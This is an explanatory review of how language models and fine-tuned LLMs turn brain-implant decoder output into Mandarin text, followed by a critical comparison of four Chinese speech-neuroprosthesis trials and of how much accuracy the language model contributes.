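Software adds logarithms instead of multiplying tiny numbers, which turns the exponent into a multiplier. English-language teams often apply the multiplier to the neural decoder's score instead of the language model's. *ALIGN* (2026) uses 0.8 for one participant with ALS and 0.5 for another, while *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) gives 0.3 for a different pipeline tested on the second participant's recordings. These settings correspond to λ values of 1.25, 2 and about 3.3, so all three give the language model more weight than the decoder.

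One likely reason is that these decoders output a new set of probabilities every 80 to 100 milliseconds. Several sets may describe the same sound, and multiplying them makes the evidence from the brain look stronger than it is. The published Chinese decoders output one set per syllable, so they need this correction less. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* describes an English system that uses one stretch of brain activity per letter. Its developers thought the language model would be too strong without a weight.

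The spelling system also has a third term, which rewards longer sentences. Without it, the system would choose short sentences too often, because each extra word multiplies the score by a number below one. Yuan and colleagues' participants had a fixed time slot for each character, so all the candidates for a sentence have the same number of syllables and no reward is necessary.

### Where P(text) comes from

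An n-gram model gets its probabilities by counting. If 我要 ("I want") occurs 10,000 times in a collection of Chinese text and 水 ("water") follows it 300 times, a 3-gram model based on characters gives 水 a probability of 0.03 after 我要. The model predicts each character from the two before it and multiplies these probabilities to score a whole sentence. Looking up a stored count takes very little computing, so the software can do it thousands of times a second.

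A 3-gram model's weakness is that it uses little context. When predicting the last syllable of "it's eleven o'clock, I want to...", it uses only 我要 ("I want to"), so it gives the same probabilities at night as at noon. The late-night switch in the example would need a model that also uses the earlier words, such as an LLM.

Rare character combinations are another problem. *Multi-Scale Residual Attention Network for Chinese Speech Recognition Through Collaborative Design* describes a system for ordinary audio whose 2-gram model excludes any pair of characters that never occurs in its training text. In a speech implant, this could make it impossible to say an unusual name, even with a clear brain signal. Many n-gram models avoid this by giving unseen combinations a small probability.

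The choice of training text can matter more than the type of model. The NeuroXess paper describes the training text for its 3-gram model in two different ways. The results section describes a Mandarin corpus that included everyday expressions and commands for devices such as a robotic arm. According to the methods section, the corpus consisted of the predefined sentences used in the experiment. If the methods section is right and the predefined sentences included the five test sentences, the language model would be picking from a short list, because P(text) would be high for the correct answers and close to zero for almost everything else.

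### Beam search

The software cannot score every possible sentence. With 416 toneless syllables, there are more than 10^26 sequences of ten, even before counting the different characters each syllable could represent. Beam search makes the problem manageable by discarding unpromising sequences as it goes.

Yuan and colleagues' version starts with up to 50 of the most probable options for the first syllable. It extends each with up to 50 options for the second syllable, adds the logarithms of the probabilities, and keeps the best 100 sequences. It then extends those with options for the third syllable, which gives up to 5,000 sequences, and again keeps the best 100. It repeats this until the end of the sentence, when it keeps the best 20. A ten-syllable sentence takes fewer than 50,000 extensions.

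The search keeps many sequences because the most probable opening may not lead to the best sentence. The decoder might give *wo you* ("I have") a slightly higher probability than *wo yao* ("I want"), and the next two syllables might be *shui jiao*, which can mean "sleep". "I want to sleep" makes much better sense than "I have sleep", but a search that kept only the top sequence would have discarded *yao* before reaching *shui jiao*. A wider beam makes this error rarer, but the search still can't recover the correct opening once it drops out of the top 100.

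The teams use information about language at different points in decoding. NeuroXess's search looks up the characters for each probable syllable and tone, takes the top ten candidates, and combines the neural and 3-gram model probabilities as it runs. Yuan and colleagues' search ranks syllable sequences by neural probability alone, but accepts only those that form words on a list. After *shui*, for example, it can continue only with syllables that complete a listed word or start a new one.

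That word list is itself a crude language model. The team built it by splitting "the decoding corpora" into words. If this refers to the study's own sentences, as seems likely, the search could produce only words that occurred in them. Ten of the 12 participants used a test set of 22 sentences with 61 different characters. In that case, the word list would have ruled out most wrong answers before the LLM received anything. A patient speaking freely would need a much larger list.

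Searching over characters takes especially large amounts of computation in Mandarin because there are so many of them. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), a paper on ordinary speech recognition, reports that a direct search needed more than a million n-gram lookups for every 40 milliseconds of Mandarin audio. Limiting the search to the smallest set of characters that together had a 99% probability, and never more than 40, made lookups 150 times faster with almost no loss of accuracy. This shortcut works best when a few characters have most of the probability. A noisy brain decoder spreads probability across many more options, so a limit of 40 would be more likely to exclude the right one.

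### Rescoring by a large language model

An LLM also estimates the probability of each word or character, but it uses all the preceding text, not just the last two or three words. This takes far more computing than looking up a count. Developers therefore usually produce a shortlist with a search that needs little computing, then run the LLM only on that shortlist, a step called rescoring.

*LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method for English. A beam search with a 5-gram model produces the 100 best sentences. An LLM with 6.7 billion parameters scores each one, and the software adds this score to the 5-gram score and the weighted neural score. The sentence with the highest total appears on the screen.

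Rescoring can't recover a sentence that is missing from the shortlist. The *Jev* study's lists of 100, which came from the recordings of an English speaker with ALS, included the correct sentence 89% of the time, so even a perfect rescorer would get 11% of sentences at least partly wrong. The highest possible share of fully correct sentences would be much lower for Yuan and colleagues, whose lists of 20 usually lacked the exact syllable sequence.

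Feng and colleagues built a Chinese version of this pipeline. Each syllable has three candidate initials and three candidate tones, which make nine possible pairs. A 5-gram model trained on billions of characters of web text ranks the possible sequences of pairs. Google's Pinyin input tool then converts the initials from the top 50 sequences into characters, much as a phone keyboard can turn "wysj" into 我要睡觉 ("I want to sleep"), and gives two suggestions for each sequence. Finally, Chinese-LLaMA-7B, an LLM with 7 billion parameters, scores the 100 resulting sentences, and the software outputs the one with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one the LLM rates as most probable.

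The LLM is useful here because the input tool produces characters for any sequence of initials, including nonsensical ones. But the last step ignores the neural decoder's scores. Among the 100 sentences, one that the decoder rated barely possible can beat its top choice by reading better. This is equivalent to making λ in the formula so large that the brain signal no longer affects the choice. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a general trade-off in speech BCIs between fluent output and faithfulness to the neural evidence, and this design strongly favors fluency.

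It also works less well for short phrases, which give the LLM little context. Feng and colleagues found lower accuracy for phrases of two or three characters than for sentences of four to eight. Their example is *qián yán*, which can mean "frontier" or "preface". The two words have the same syllables and tones, so the LLM needs surrounding words to tell them apart. This is a practical problem for patients, who may often want to say just a word or two.

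The LLM can score candidates during the search, not only at the end. *LightBeam* runs a smaller one, with 1 billion parameters, about once a second and replaces the surviving candidates' n-gram scores with the LLM's. This makes good candidates less likely to be dropped early, and Feghhi and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when they used the LLM only at the end. However, the text on the screen may keep changing if the two models rank the candidates differently.

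*LightBeam* also keeps several spellings of words that sound alike until later words make clear which is right. If it immediately chose the most common spelling, it would write "There" and could never arrive at "They're happy". A Mandarin version would have to keep alternatives for nearly every syllable, which would make the search much larger.

### How Yuan and colleagues trained an LLM to read syllables

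Yuan and colleagues trained an LLM to turn toneless syllables directly into characters, so it can write sentences that were not on the shortlist. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. Without further training, it was useless for this task and sometimes wrote sentences unrelated to what the person had said. Much larger commercial models did better, but hospitals often keep patient data on systems with no outside connection, so the team wanted a model small enough to run on site.

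The team first enlarged the model's vocabulary. An LLM processes text in chunks called tokens, and only 202 of the 416 toneless syllables had their own token. The model had to piece together the other 214 from fragments, so the team added a token for each.

The participants' training recordings contained only single characters, so the LLM could not learn about sentences from them. The team instead converted simple Chinese sentences from two public datasets into toneless Pinyin. It then trained the LLM on three tasks in turn, each time adjusting a small set of added weights rather than all 7 billion parameters.

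In the first task, translation, the model received the correct syllables for a sentence and had to produce the characters. This connected the syllables, an unfamiliar form of writing, to the Chinese it had already learned.

In the next step, ranking, the model received 20 versions of a syllable sequence and had to pick the three closest to the original. The public datasets contained only correct sentences, so the team created the mistakes itself. It replaced up to 90% of the syllables in each version and left a few versions unchanged. A syllable that formed a word on its own could become any other syllable. If a syllable belonged to a longer word, the team swapped the whole word for another that differed by one syllable, so *shui jiao* ("sleep") might become *shui guo* ("fruit"). The beam search accepts only listed words, so its own mistakes also tend to look like words.

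In the final task, correction, the model received three candidates and had to write the correct sentence. The team used the three candidates the model itself had picked in the ranking task, rather than the three with the fewest errors. The model's picks were sometimes poor, which prepared it for the candidates it would get in actual use.

In use, the same model runs twice, first to cut the 20 candidates from the beam search to three, then to write one sentence from those three. The team added the first step because giving a model all 20 candidates did not consistently work better than giving it three. The bad candidates probably obscured the good ones.

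An invented example shows why three candidates can be better than one. Suppose the woman tries to say *wo yao shui jiao*, "I want to sleep", and the model has picked these three:

- *wo you shui jiao* ("I have sleep")
- *wo yao shui guo* ("I want fruit")
- *wo yao xi jiao* ("I want to wash my feet")

Each of the three sequences has one wrong syllable. But at every position, two of the three have the correct syllable, so the model can reconstruct the sentence by combining them. It could also produce "I want fruit", which is valid Chinese. Even the correct syllables are ambiguous, because without tones *shui jiao* can also mean "boiled dumplings".

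Where the team created training errors by replacing syllables at random, the LLM could not learn which sounds a particular patient's decoder tends to confuse. If one person's *shi* often comes out as *si*, that mistake was no more likely in the training data than one between *shi* and *ma*. However, the team did not have to train a separate LLM for every patient.

The model also converts the syllables only after the person has finished the sentence. At the study's pace of three seconds per character, someone saying a ten-character sentence would see no text for half a minute. The team lists this as a limitation and suggests converting syllables as they arrive and updating the text along the way. The early text would be based on less context and would probably need correcting more often.

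### Giving the LLM the probabilities

In the formula, a syllable with a probability of 0.50 counts for more than one with 0.15. Yuan and colleagues' procedure loses most of this information. The beam search uses the probabilities to choose its 20 candidates, but the LLM receives only the syllables. The team also shuffled the candidates during ranking training, so the model could not learn from their order which ones the neural decoder favoured. The procedure has no λ that an engineer could lower if the LLM outweighed the brain signal too often.

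An LLM could receive the uncertainty directly. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and *MAS-BIT* (2026) describes a method from speech recognition that mixes these lists in proportion to the recogniser's probabilities. In the water-or-sleep example, the LLM would receive a blend of 50% *shui*, 35% *sui* and 15% *shu*, and could use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. No Chinese team has reported trying this with a speech implant.

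Other developers skip the syllables or phonemes and train an LLM to produce text from brain activity. *MAS-BIT* describes this as the more recent approach in English. But Feghhi and colleagues write that such systems have performed substantially worse than a conventional search, probably because there are too few brain recordings to train them. Mandarin datasets are even smaller than the two English benchmarks, which contain more than 10,000 sentences from each person.

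A large model may not be necessary. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) paired a small network pretrained on speech with a 5-gram model and reached a word error rate of 1.62% on one of the English benchmarks. Several LLMs, including one with 8 billion parameters, did worse when they replaced the small network. The result may not carry over to Mandarin, which is more ambiguous. The sounds of an English word usually determine its spelling, so an n-gram model has fairly little ambiguity to resolve. A toneless Mandarin syllable can match dozens of characters, and the words needed to choose between them may come well before the few that an n-gram model uses.

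## What have the Chinese trials shown in patients?

One team says its implant is the most accurate so far for Mandarin speech and lets a woman with ALS say whatever she likes. But the team has published no paper on it, and she is the only person who has tried it. The trial with the most public documentation tested a woman with epilepsy, who could already speak, on five fixed sentences.

### NeuroXess and Huashan: one woman, 394 syllables

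The 43-year-old participant came to Huashan Hospital so that doctors could find where her seizures started. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* reports that the electrode sheet stayed on her brain for 13 days. Surgeons then removed it and, in a second operation, cut out the tissue causing the seizures. She therefore never used the implant outside hospital.

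The patient had little schooling and could not read Pinyin, so for each syllable the team looked for a character she could read, and played a recording if she knew none. The final list of 394 syllables covers more than 98% of daily speech, according to Pandaily's *Mandarin Chinese Decoded from Brain Signals*. She read each character aloud three times in a row, at about 30 characters a minute. Speech-recognition software checked her pronunciation and turned the character green when it was correct.

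The network's 71.2% accuracy on single syllables may be somewhat inflated. The team randomly set aside a tenth of the readings for testing, trained the network on 63% and used the rest to check its progress. Because the woman repeated each character, a random split would mean that for about 86% of the test readings, the network had trained on another reading of the same character from a few seconds before or after. Brain signals recorded so close together share background activity unrelated to speech, which could help the network match them.

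The recording schedule may also have helped the network identify syllables. She read 130 of the syllables on days 3 to 7 and the other 264 on days 8 to 11. A network that could distinguish the two periods could rule out at least a third of the syllables without using any speech signal. The team found very little drift between days, so this effect may be small.

The live sentence test avoids both problems, because it took place on day 11 and the network had trained only on data from earlier days. The woman read five sentences, six times each. The system got 73.1% of characters right with a 3-gram language model and 61.5% without it. With the language model, it produced 49.7 characters a minute.

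The test used only five sentences, which probably had 26 characters in total, because the accuracies and the limits of their confidence intervals are all multiples of 1/26. If so, 73.1% means 19 of the 26 characters were correct, with a 99% confidence interval of 16 to 21. The team had also fine-tuned the network on sentences the woman read during the first ten days, and these may have included the same five.

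Pandaily and the Chinese news site 环球网 both give a latency of 65 milliseconds per syllable. The full delay must be longer, because the decoder uses brain activity from the 700 milliseconds after the woman starts a syllable. The 65 milliseconds is probably the computing time after that, which would make a decoded syllable ready about three-quarters of a second after she began to say it.

She also used her decoded speech to control a robotic arm, speak through a digital avatar and chat with an LLM. The LLM only replied to her, while the 3-gram model helped decode her speech. In the arm demonstration, the system got 78.3% of characters right but only 54.0% of whole commands, even though no command was longer than three characters. Whole-command accuracy matters more to someone relying on the arm, because one wrong character may make it do nothing or do the wrong thing.

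### INSIDE, Yansi and Huashan: ten people, 54 characters

The trial by INSIDE, the Yansi Institute and Huashan needed much less training. Its ten participants, all with epilepsy, trained for 100 minutes on average, according to CGTN's *Shanghai BCI breakthrough translates thoughts into fluent Chinese* (2025). At the reading pace of NeuroXess's participant, they could have read each of the 54 characters more than 50 times in that period.

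The Shanghai government reports that the system recognised over 83% of initials and over 84% of "vowels", presumably meaning finals. If errors in the two were independent, the system would get a whole toneless syllable right about 70% of the time. NeuroXess reached a similar 71.2%, but its network chose between 394 syllables, whereas 54 characters can have at most 54 different syllables. Neither CGTN nor the Shanghai government says how many initials and finals the system had to tell apart, or whether the figures are averages across the ten people.

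A system trained on 54 characters could reportedly decode 1,951. This is possible because a decoder that has learned *m* from *ma* and *ao* from *hao* can in principle produce *mao*, the syllable for "cat". With an average of eight common characters per syllable, about 240 syllables would cover 1,951 characters.

That number is how many characters the system can output, and it doesn't measure how often the system outputs the right one. CGTN writes that the system interpreted the new words "correctly", but gives no accuracy for them. New combinations can be much harder to decode than familiar ones, as the depth-probe study of 12 people with epilepsy found.

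CGTN also reports that the system generated complete sentences in under half a second, with virtually no limit on length. It gives no accuracy figure for the sentences either. CGTN describes people communicating "through their thoughts alone", but according to the Shanghai government, they were reading aloud. Neither source cites a paper.

The short training time may be the most useful result for patients. INSIDE's chief scientist, Li Meng, says the team trained its model on Huashan's large database of recordings from inside the skull. If patterns from other people's brains shortened the training, someone with ALS might need far less than the nine hours of recordings that NeuroXess collected. INSIDE could test this by training the same decoder with and without the database and comparing the two on people whose recordings it had never used.

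### Beinao-1: a woman with ALS and a limited vocabulary

The participant in Beijing's Beinao-1 trial was much closer to the intended users: a 67-year-old woman who had lost the ability to speak because of ALS. She used the implant to express whole sentences, such as a request for water or a wish to go for a walk with her family, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Moves Ahead with Research into Brain-computer Interfaces* (2025).

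Inside BCI reports that the system reached 52% accuracy in real time on a limited set of words, but doesn't give the number of words. Without it, the accuracy is hard to judge, because random guessing would be right half the time with two words and 2% of the time with 50.

The sentences are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy. If each word had a 52% chance of being right, the system would get a four-word sentence entirely right only about 7% of the time. The reported sentences may be the successful attempts, a language model may have corrected the wrong words, or the woman may have been choosing whole requests from a list. The Academy writes that the system decoded her signals into "language intentions", which could describe any of these.

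Accuracy was much lower than in the other trials, and one participant is too few to show why. The electrodes sit outside the dura, which weakens the signal. ALS may also have changed the signal, or she may have had too little training.

More people have received Beinao-1 since then, but this has added little evidence about speech. In March 2026 the neurosurgeon Zhao Jizong said that seven patients had the implant and that all had regained movement and speech functions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Brain-Computer Interface Development Shifts into High Gear* (2026) reports his remarks but gives neither speech measurements nor the number of patients who had trouble speaking before the implant. *中国初の中国語の2標的型BMIの臨床試験に成功* (2026), in the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online, links to a November report of more than 40 implants, whose headline mentions restoring movement to people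 with paralysis, not speech.

### StairMed and Huashan: a woman with ALS who can say anything

The StairMed participant is a 53-year-old former nursery teacher. The team identifies her only by her surname, Li. In 2024 her speech became slurred and her arms weakened, and doctors diagnosed her with ALS in 2025. 江 reports that she had surgery on 1 September 2026, sat up to eat on the fourth day and began training with the implants after a week.

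Her training began with 500 sentences of greetings and everyday conversation, then moved on to a wider range and finally to whatever she wanted to say. After more than a month, the team tested her on free expression. The system got over 95% of characters right at about 80 a minute when she tried to speak aloud, and over 90% at about 110 a minute when she recited the words silently. The same figures appear in *让渐冻症患者“开口说话”* (任, 2026), on the website of Fudan University, which Huashan is affiliated with.

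It is unclear what "silently" means here. The Chinese term, 默念, can mean reciting in one's head. But 任 also writes that Li only has to move her lips slightly for text to appear, while 江 describes her as trying to say the words in her mind. If she was mouthing them, her brain was still sending movement commands to her lips and tongue. The result would then be weak evidence about decoding purely imagined speech, which is probably harder.

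The team has not explained why silent speech was faster. One likely reason is that ALS makes it slow and tiring for her to produce sound. Silent speech also led to more errors. If errors are independent, about 60% of ten-character sentences would be completely right at 95% accuracy, but only about 35% at 90%.

Free expression is also hard to score because only Li knows what she meant to say, whereas in a reading test the correct text is on the screen. Even her husband could understand only a small part of her speech. She could confirm each sentence with a gesture, or spell out corrections some other way, but 江, 任, 李 and 王 don't explain how the team checked her sentences. The method matters because an LLM usually produces sensible sentences even when it gets the meaning wrong, and a tired user might accept one that was nearly right.

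That LLM has tens of billions of parameters and corrects the decoder's output, according to 江. The accuracy figures therefore measure the combined performance of the implants, decoder and LLM. 江 does not say how many sentences the test included, or whether the results came from one good session or several days.

The test was open-ended in that the system could, in theory, produce any Chinese character, but Li may have used mostly common words, perhaps in phrases similar to the 500 sentences she had practised. Her quoted remarks suggest a wider range. In one, she said she was speaking more and more clearly and that her life now had something to look forward to. The remarks are some evidence that the system can handle unscripted speech, though the team and the reporters presumably chose which ones to quote.

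StairMed registered the trial before Li's operation, which is one reason for more confidence. Registration makes it harder for a team to leave out participants who do badly, because outsiders know how many to expect. The registry entry, NCT07647315, dates from no later than June 2026 and lists a planned enrolment of four participants aged 18 to 80. The trial has no comparison group, according to the copy of the entry in Tundra Space's *Wireless Implantable Mandarin Chinese Speech Neuroprosthesis Evaluation*. The entry's summary also sets no target for accuracy or speed, so StairMed could still choose afterwards which measurements to emphasise.

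### The four trials compared

A dash means that the reports discussed above give no figure.

| | NeuroXess and Huashan | INSIDE, Yansi and Huashan | Beinao-1 | StairMed and Huashan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | Woman of 43 with epilepsy and normal speech | Ten people with epilepsy, able to read aloud | Woman of 67 with ALS, unable to speak | Woman of 53 with ALS, very hard to understand |
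| **Implant** | 256 channels on the surface of the cortex, for 13 days | Electrodes inside the skull | 128 channels outside the dura | 512 channels within the cortex, in two areas |
| **Training** | About 9 hours of recordings over 9 days | 100 minutes on average | – | More than a month |
| **Test** | 394 single syllables; five fixed sentences | Initials and finals | Limited set of words | Free expression |
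| **Accuracy** | 71.2% of syllables; 73.1% of characters in sentences | Over 83% of initials; over 84% of finals | 52% | Over 95% of characters aloud; over 90% silently |
| **Characters a minute** | 49.7 | – | – | About 80 aloud; about 110 silently |
| **Language model** | 3-gram | – | – | Unnamed Chinese LLM |
| **Publication** | *Science Advances*, November 2025 | No paper cited | No paper cited | Unpublished |

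The implants can't be ranked by their accuracy figures, because each team measured something different. An initial is one of at most 21 options, while a character in free speech is one of thousands. The StairMed system is probably the best of the four, since its test appears to have been the hardest and its reported accuracy is the highest. But the team had the most training time and by far the largest known language model, so the result does not show that its electrodes are better.

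### Why results from people who can speak may not carry over

People with epilepsy are convenient volunteers because doctors already need to put electrodes in their brains. They also provide much better training data than people who have lost their speech, because researchers can hear what they say. The NeuroXess team used a microphone to time each syllable, corrected the label when its participant mispronounced something, and discarded recordings with serious stumbles.

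If a person makes no intelligible sound, no one can label their attempts at speech by ear. When someone with ALS tries to say *shi* but their tongue moves differently each time, the team has to give every attempt the same label. The person may also attempt the wrong word or lose their place in the list without anybody noticing. A network trained on this data therefore learns from some wrong labels.

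For decoding speech, being able to move the mouth may matter more than making a sound. 谢, 秦 and colleagues tested this at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software with 128 electrodes on one volunteer's scalp. Their poster, *非侵入信号神经语音解码*, describes about 11 hours of recordings of vowels and of phrases useful in a hospital, such as "toilet" and "headache". The volunteer spoke normally, spoke with noise drowning out their own voice, mouthed the words, or imagined saying them without moving.

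Phrase recognition was only slightly worse with noise or mouthing than with normal speech, but much worse when the volunteer only imagined the words. This suggests that a decoder can work without the sound of the person's voice, as long as they still try to move their mouth. However, scalp electrodes also pick up electrical activity from facial muscles, which is present during mouthing but not imagining. This could account for part of the drop. The gap might be smaller with an implant, which picks up far less muscle activity.

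Li's results are the best evidence so far that a brain implant can decode Mandarin accurately in someone with ALS. But she can still move her lips and make some sound, so when she tried to speak aloud, a microphone could have helped the team time her syllables, even if nobody could understand them. It is not yet known whether the system would work as well for someone whose face and throat are completely paralysed.

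In other ways, tests on people with epilepsy may underestimate what an implant can do. Doctors place the electrodes to find seizures, not to cover the speech areas, and remove them after a week or two, just as the participant is getting used to the decoder and the decoder is adapting to the participant. StairMed and Huashan could choose the best positions for speech and then train for more than a month. Researchers therefore can't easily use results from one group to predict results in the other.

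StairMed and Huashan also hope to help people with aphasia after a stroke. Many people with aphasia can move their mouths but struggle to find words or put them together, because the stroke has damaged the brain's language areas. An implant that reads mouth movements would reproduce the wrong word if the person tried to say it. The NeuroXess paper suggests, as future work, also recording from areas that process meaning and grammar.

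### Why fixed sentences make a decoder look better

Suppose a decoder gets 60% of syllables right, and a person says a five-syllable sentence. In an open test, the decoder has only about an 8% chance of getting the whole sentence right by itself. Now suppose the person is reading one of five sentences that share no syllables, and the software is given those five sentences. One correct syllable is usually enough to identify the sentence, and the decoder has a 99% chance of getting at least one. The same brain signals could therefore produce a nearly perfect result or a very poor one, depending on the test.

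In NeuroXess's sentence test, a microphone detected each syllable, which in effect gave the system the length of the sentence. Sentences in the study's reading task ranged from 2 to 11 characters. If the five test sentences all had different lengths, software with access to the list could have identified each one by counting syllables, without decoding any of them correctly.

NeuroXess's system does not seem to have taken full advantage of the small set of five known sentences. It built its output character by character, and software that picked one of the five should have scored well above 73.1%. The small set may still have helped, because the network and the language model could both have learned from the sentences in advance.

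Other studies also show that a percentage means little without the details of the test. Feng and colleagues reported a median character accuracy of 71.00% in their best participant, almost the same as NeuroXess's 73.1%. But their system could choose from the full range of Chinese characters, which is a much harder task. In other ways, the comparison favours Feng and colleagues, because they decoded the recordings afterwards and the figure is for the best of four participants. Zhang and colleagues, whose test had only ten sentences, also reported that guessing would get 95.3% of words wrong, which helps readers judge how hard the test was.

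A decoder that works only with a short list of phrases can still be valuable. Someone who cannot speak or move might be glad to have 20 reliable phrases for pain, thirst or a wish to be turned over in bed. For that purpose, the team should test those exact phrases and report how often the system picks the wrong one.

To test open conversation, StairMed and Huashan could ask Li to read several hundred new sentences, chosen by someone outside the team and absent from all the training data. They could then compare the system's output with the correct text. In a separate test, Li could converse freely and mark each sentence as right or wrong before anyone else reacts to it.

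## How much of the accuracy comes from the language model?

How much the language model contributes to accuracy depends on what it is compared with. Without one, a Mandarin speech implant would get most characters wrong. When tone is ignored, each syllable matches eight common characters on average, so a system that identified every syllable correctly but chose characters at random would get only about one in eight right.

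Replacing an older method that can also choose characters is a harder test for an LLM. In the one Mandarin study that did this, an LLM that compared several candidate sequences removed about a quarter of the errors. English studies suggest that better neural decoders and recordings matter at least as much.

### Replacing an input method with an LLM

Yuan and colleagues ran the Mandarin comparison on recordings from people with epilepsy, rather than decoding live. For their baseline, they took the most probable syllable sequence from the beam search and converted it to characters with a conventional input-method program, which uses a word list and a simple language model. On average, it got 49.31% of characters wrong.

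The team then gave the same syllable sequence to its trained LLM, which lowered the CER by 6.86 percentage points. Giving the LLM three sequences instead of one lowered it by another 2.80 points. In the full procedure, where the LLM chose the best three of 20 sequences before writing the sentence, the CER was 35.92%. That is between three and four wrong characters in a ten-character sentence, instead of about five.

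The team also tried to decode sentences that the participants listened to. The full procedure lowered the error rate there too, from 52.42% to 40.31%, so the improvement does not depend on one set of recordings.

Replacing the input method accounted for only about half of the 13.4-point improvement in spoken sentences. The rest came from using more candidates, which the team did not try with the input method. A conventional language model can also score 20 candidates and pick the best, so it might have achieved some of the same gain.

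The team had also trained the LLM on sentences prepared for this task, whereas the input method was an off-the-shelf package. A large n-gram model trained on the same sentences would be a fairer comparison, but Yuan and colleagues did not report testing one.

### Training mattered more than size

The same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had a CER of 104.84% without training for the task. An error rate can exceed 100% when a model adds characters that nobody said. A version with 72 billion parameters reached 55.38%, which was still worse than the input method. Training the small model lowered its error rate by 69 points, compared with 49 points from switching to the larger model.

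The team also tested six large commercial models. The best on spoken sentences, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, got about 41% of characters wrong, five percentage points more than the trained model. Models from Chinese developers had no clear advantage over American ones, even though the task was to read Pinyin.

This comparison is weak evidence about the best models available now. The commercial models date from 2025 or earlier, and the team did not train them for the task. It also turned off their reasoning modes because a speech implant has to respond quickly. A newer model might well beat the trained one, particularly if it had time to reason.

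### Small gains in the neural decoder add up

When Yuan and colleagues used a slightly more accurate neural decoder, the share of candidate lists containing the exact syllable sequence more than doubled, because errors accumulate over a sentence.

The team compared the networks by their candidate lists and the language models by their finished sentences. The two gains are therefore on different scales, and it is hard to say whether the network or the LLM helped more.

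### NeuroXess: fewer errors, slightly slower

In NeuroXess and Huashan's live sentence test, a 3-gram model raised character accuracy from 61.5% to 73.1%. According to *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, the model also slowed output from 56.7 to 49.7 characters a minute, adding 0.15 seconds per character.

The number of correct characters per minute barely changed, from about 35 to 36, but the number of wrong characters fell from about 22 to 13. This helps the user, who has to notice and correct each mistake or hope the listener can guess what was meant.

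The evidence for the improvement is weak. If the five test sentences had 26 characters in total, as the percentages suggest, the language model increased the number of correct characters by only three. The team found a statistically significant difference across six trials, but every trial used the same sentences.

The result could also exaggerate the value of a language model, because the 3-gram model may have learned from the test sentences. It could instead understate that value, because something else seems to have helped the version without the 3-gram model choose characters. Mandarin has about 2.7 common characters for each tonal syllable, so a system choosing among them at random should have scored far below that version's 61.5%. The system's dictionary may have listed few characters besides those in the experiment, which would have left the 3-gram model little ambiguity to resolve.

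### Testing the parts separately in English

The evidence is better for English because American researchers have released brain recordings from two people with ALS, known as T12 and T15. In the Brain-to-Text benchmarks, developers decode sentences from these recordings, and the organisers keep the correct text private. Everyone starts from the same brain signals, so a better score must come from better software.

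*Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024) reports that the organisers' own system for T12, which combined a neural decoder, a 5-gram model and an LLM, had a word error rate of 9.7%, while the best entrant reached 5.8%. But leading entrants often change several parts at once. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* (2025) describes an entry in which ten neural networks each decoded the sentence and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 chose the final text, so its score does not separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of using ten networks.

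*Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, by Feng and colleagues (not the team behind the Mandarin depth-probe study), separates the effects of the neural decoder and the language model more clearly. The team paired three neural decoders with the same set of language models and tested every combination on T15's recordings. The table gives some of the word error rates.

| Neural decoder | No separate language model | "Mismatched" 5-gram | Standard 5-gram |
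|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, an older recurrent network | 10.93% | 9.26% | 5.41% |
| Transformer | 10.52% | 8.75% | 3.81% |
| The team's own network | 6.81% | 6.24% | 2.57% |

The error rate is 8.36 points lower at the bottom right of the table than at the top left. Adding the standard 5-gram model to the GRU first lowers it by 5.52 points, and switching to the better network then lowers it by another 2.84. If the network is changed first, adding the language model lowers the error rate by 4.24 points. The language model accounts for between half and two-thirds of the total improvement, depending on the order.

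How much a language model helps also depends on the text it learns from. The standard 5-gram model lowered the error rate of the team's own network by 4.24 points, but the "mismatched" one, presumably trained on text less like the test sentences, lowered it by only 0.57. A patient who talks about unusual subjects could also lose much of the benefit.

These numbers are approximate. Elsewhere, the paper gives 8.62% for what appears to be the same Transformer setup without a separate language model, almost two points lower than the figure in this comparison.

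### A hidden language model

Even the results without a separate language model rely on knowledge of English. The team's system passes brain features to Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on a large amount of recorded speech. Whisper writes a sentence piece by piece, using the words it has already written to help predict the next ones.

The error rates show the effect. The team's network got 8.96% of letters wrong, apparently before Whisper processed its output, but only 6.81% of the final words were wrong. If letter errors were independent, a 9% letter error rate would put at least one error in more than a third of five-letter words.

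*End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (2026) tests a network that uses no language model and picks the most probable letter at each moment. It got 23.80% of letters wrong on T15's recordings. At that rate, about three-quarters of five-letter words would contain a mistake, so the raw output would be hard to read. The neural network is also weaker, which explains part of the difference from systems that use a language model.

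The neural decoder also has to give the language model well-calibrated probabilities. Feng and colleagues trained one version of their network until it overfitted its training data. This version got fewer phonemes wrong than the normal one (6.21% against 6.88%) but more words wrong (8.03% against 6.81%). The team found that its probabilities were overconfident. A language model is unlikely to correct a sound if the decoder gives almost no probability to the alternatives.

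### Do English systems need an LLM?

When Feng and colleagues replaced their small version of Whisper (244 million parameters) with the LLM Llama 3.1 (8 billion), the word error rate rose from 6.81% to at least 10.52%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM trained on audio, the rate was 8.30%. The team concluded that training on speech matters more than size, because brain features are more like sound than text.

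However, the largest version of Whisper, at 14.60%, did much worse than the small one, although both were trained on speech. The team attributes such results to large models overfitting the limited brain data. It also designed its system around the small version, so it may have tuned the others less carefully.

These LLMs had to interpret brain features directly. LLMs do help with the easier task of choosing between finished sentences. *Brain2Speech-Net* (2026) reports that adding an LLM to a system with a 5-gram model lowered the word error rate from 19.7% to 17.2%. The gain is modest because the 5-gram model had already corrected many of the errors.

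The LLM's contribution is harder to isolate in other comparisons. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) reviews a test of *LightBeam*, the English system that runs an LLM during its search. The test kept the neural decoder fixed but changed the n-gram model, the LLM and the search method together, and adapted the language models to the benchmark's text, so an improvement can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

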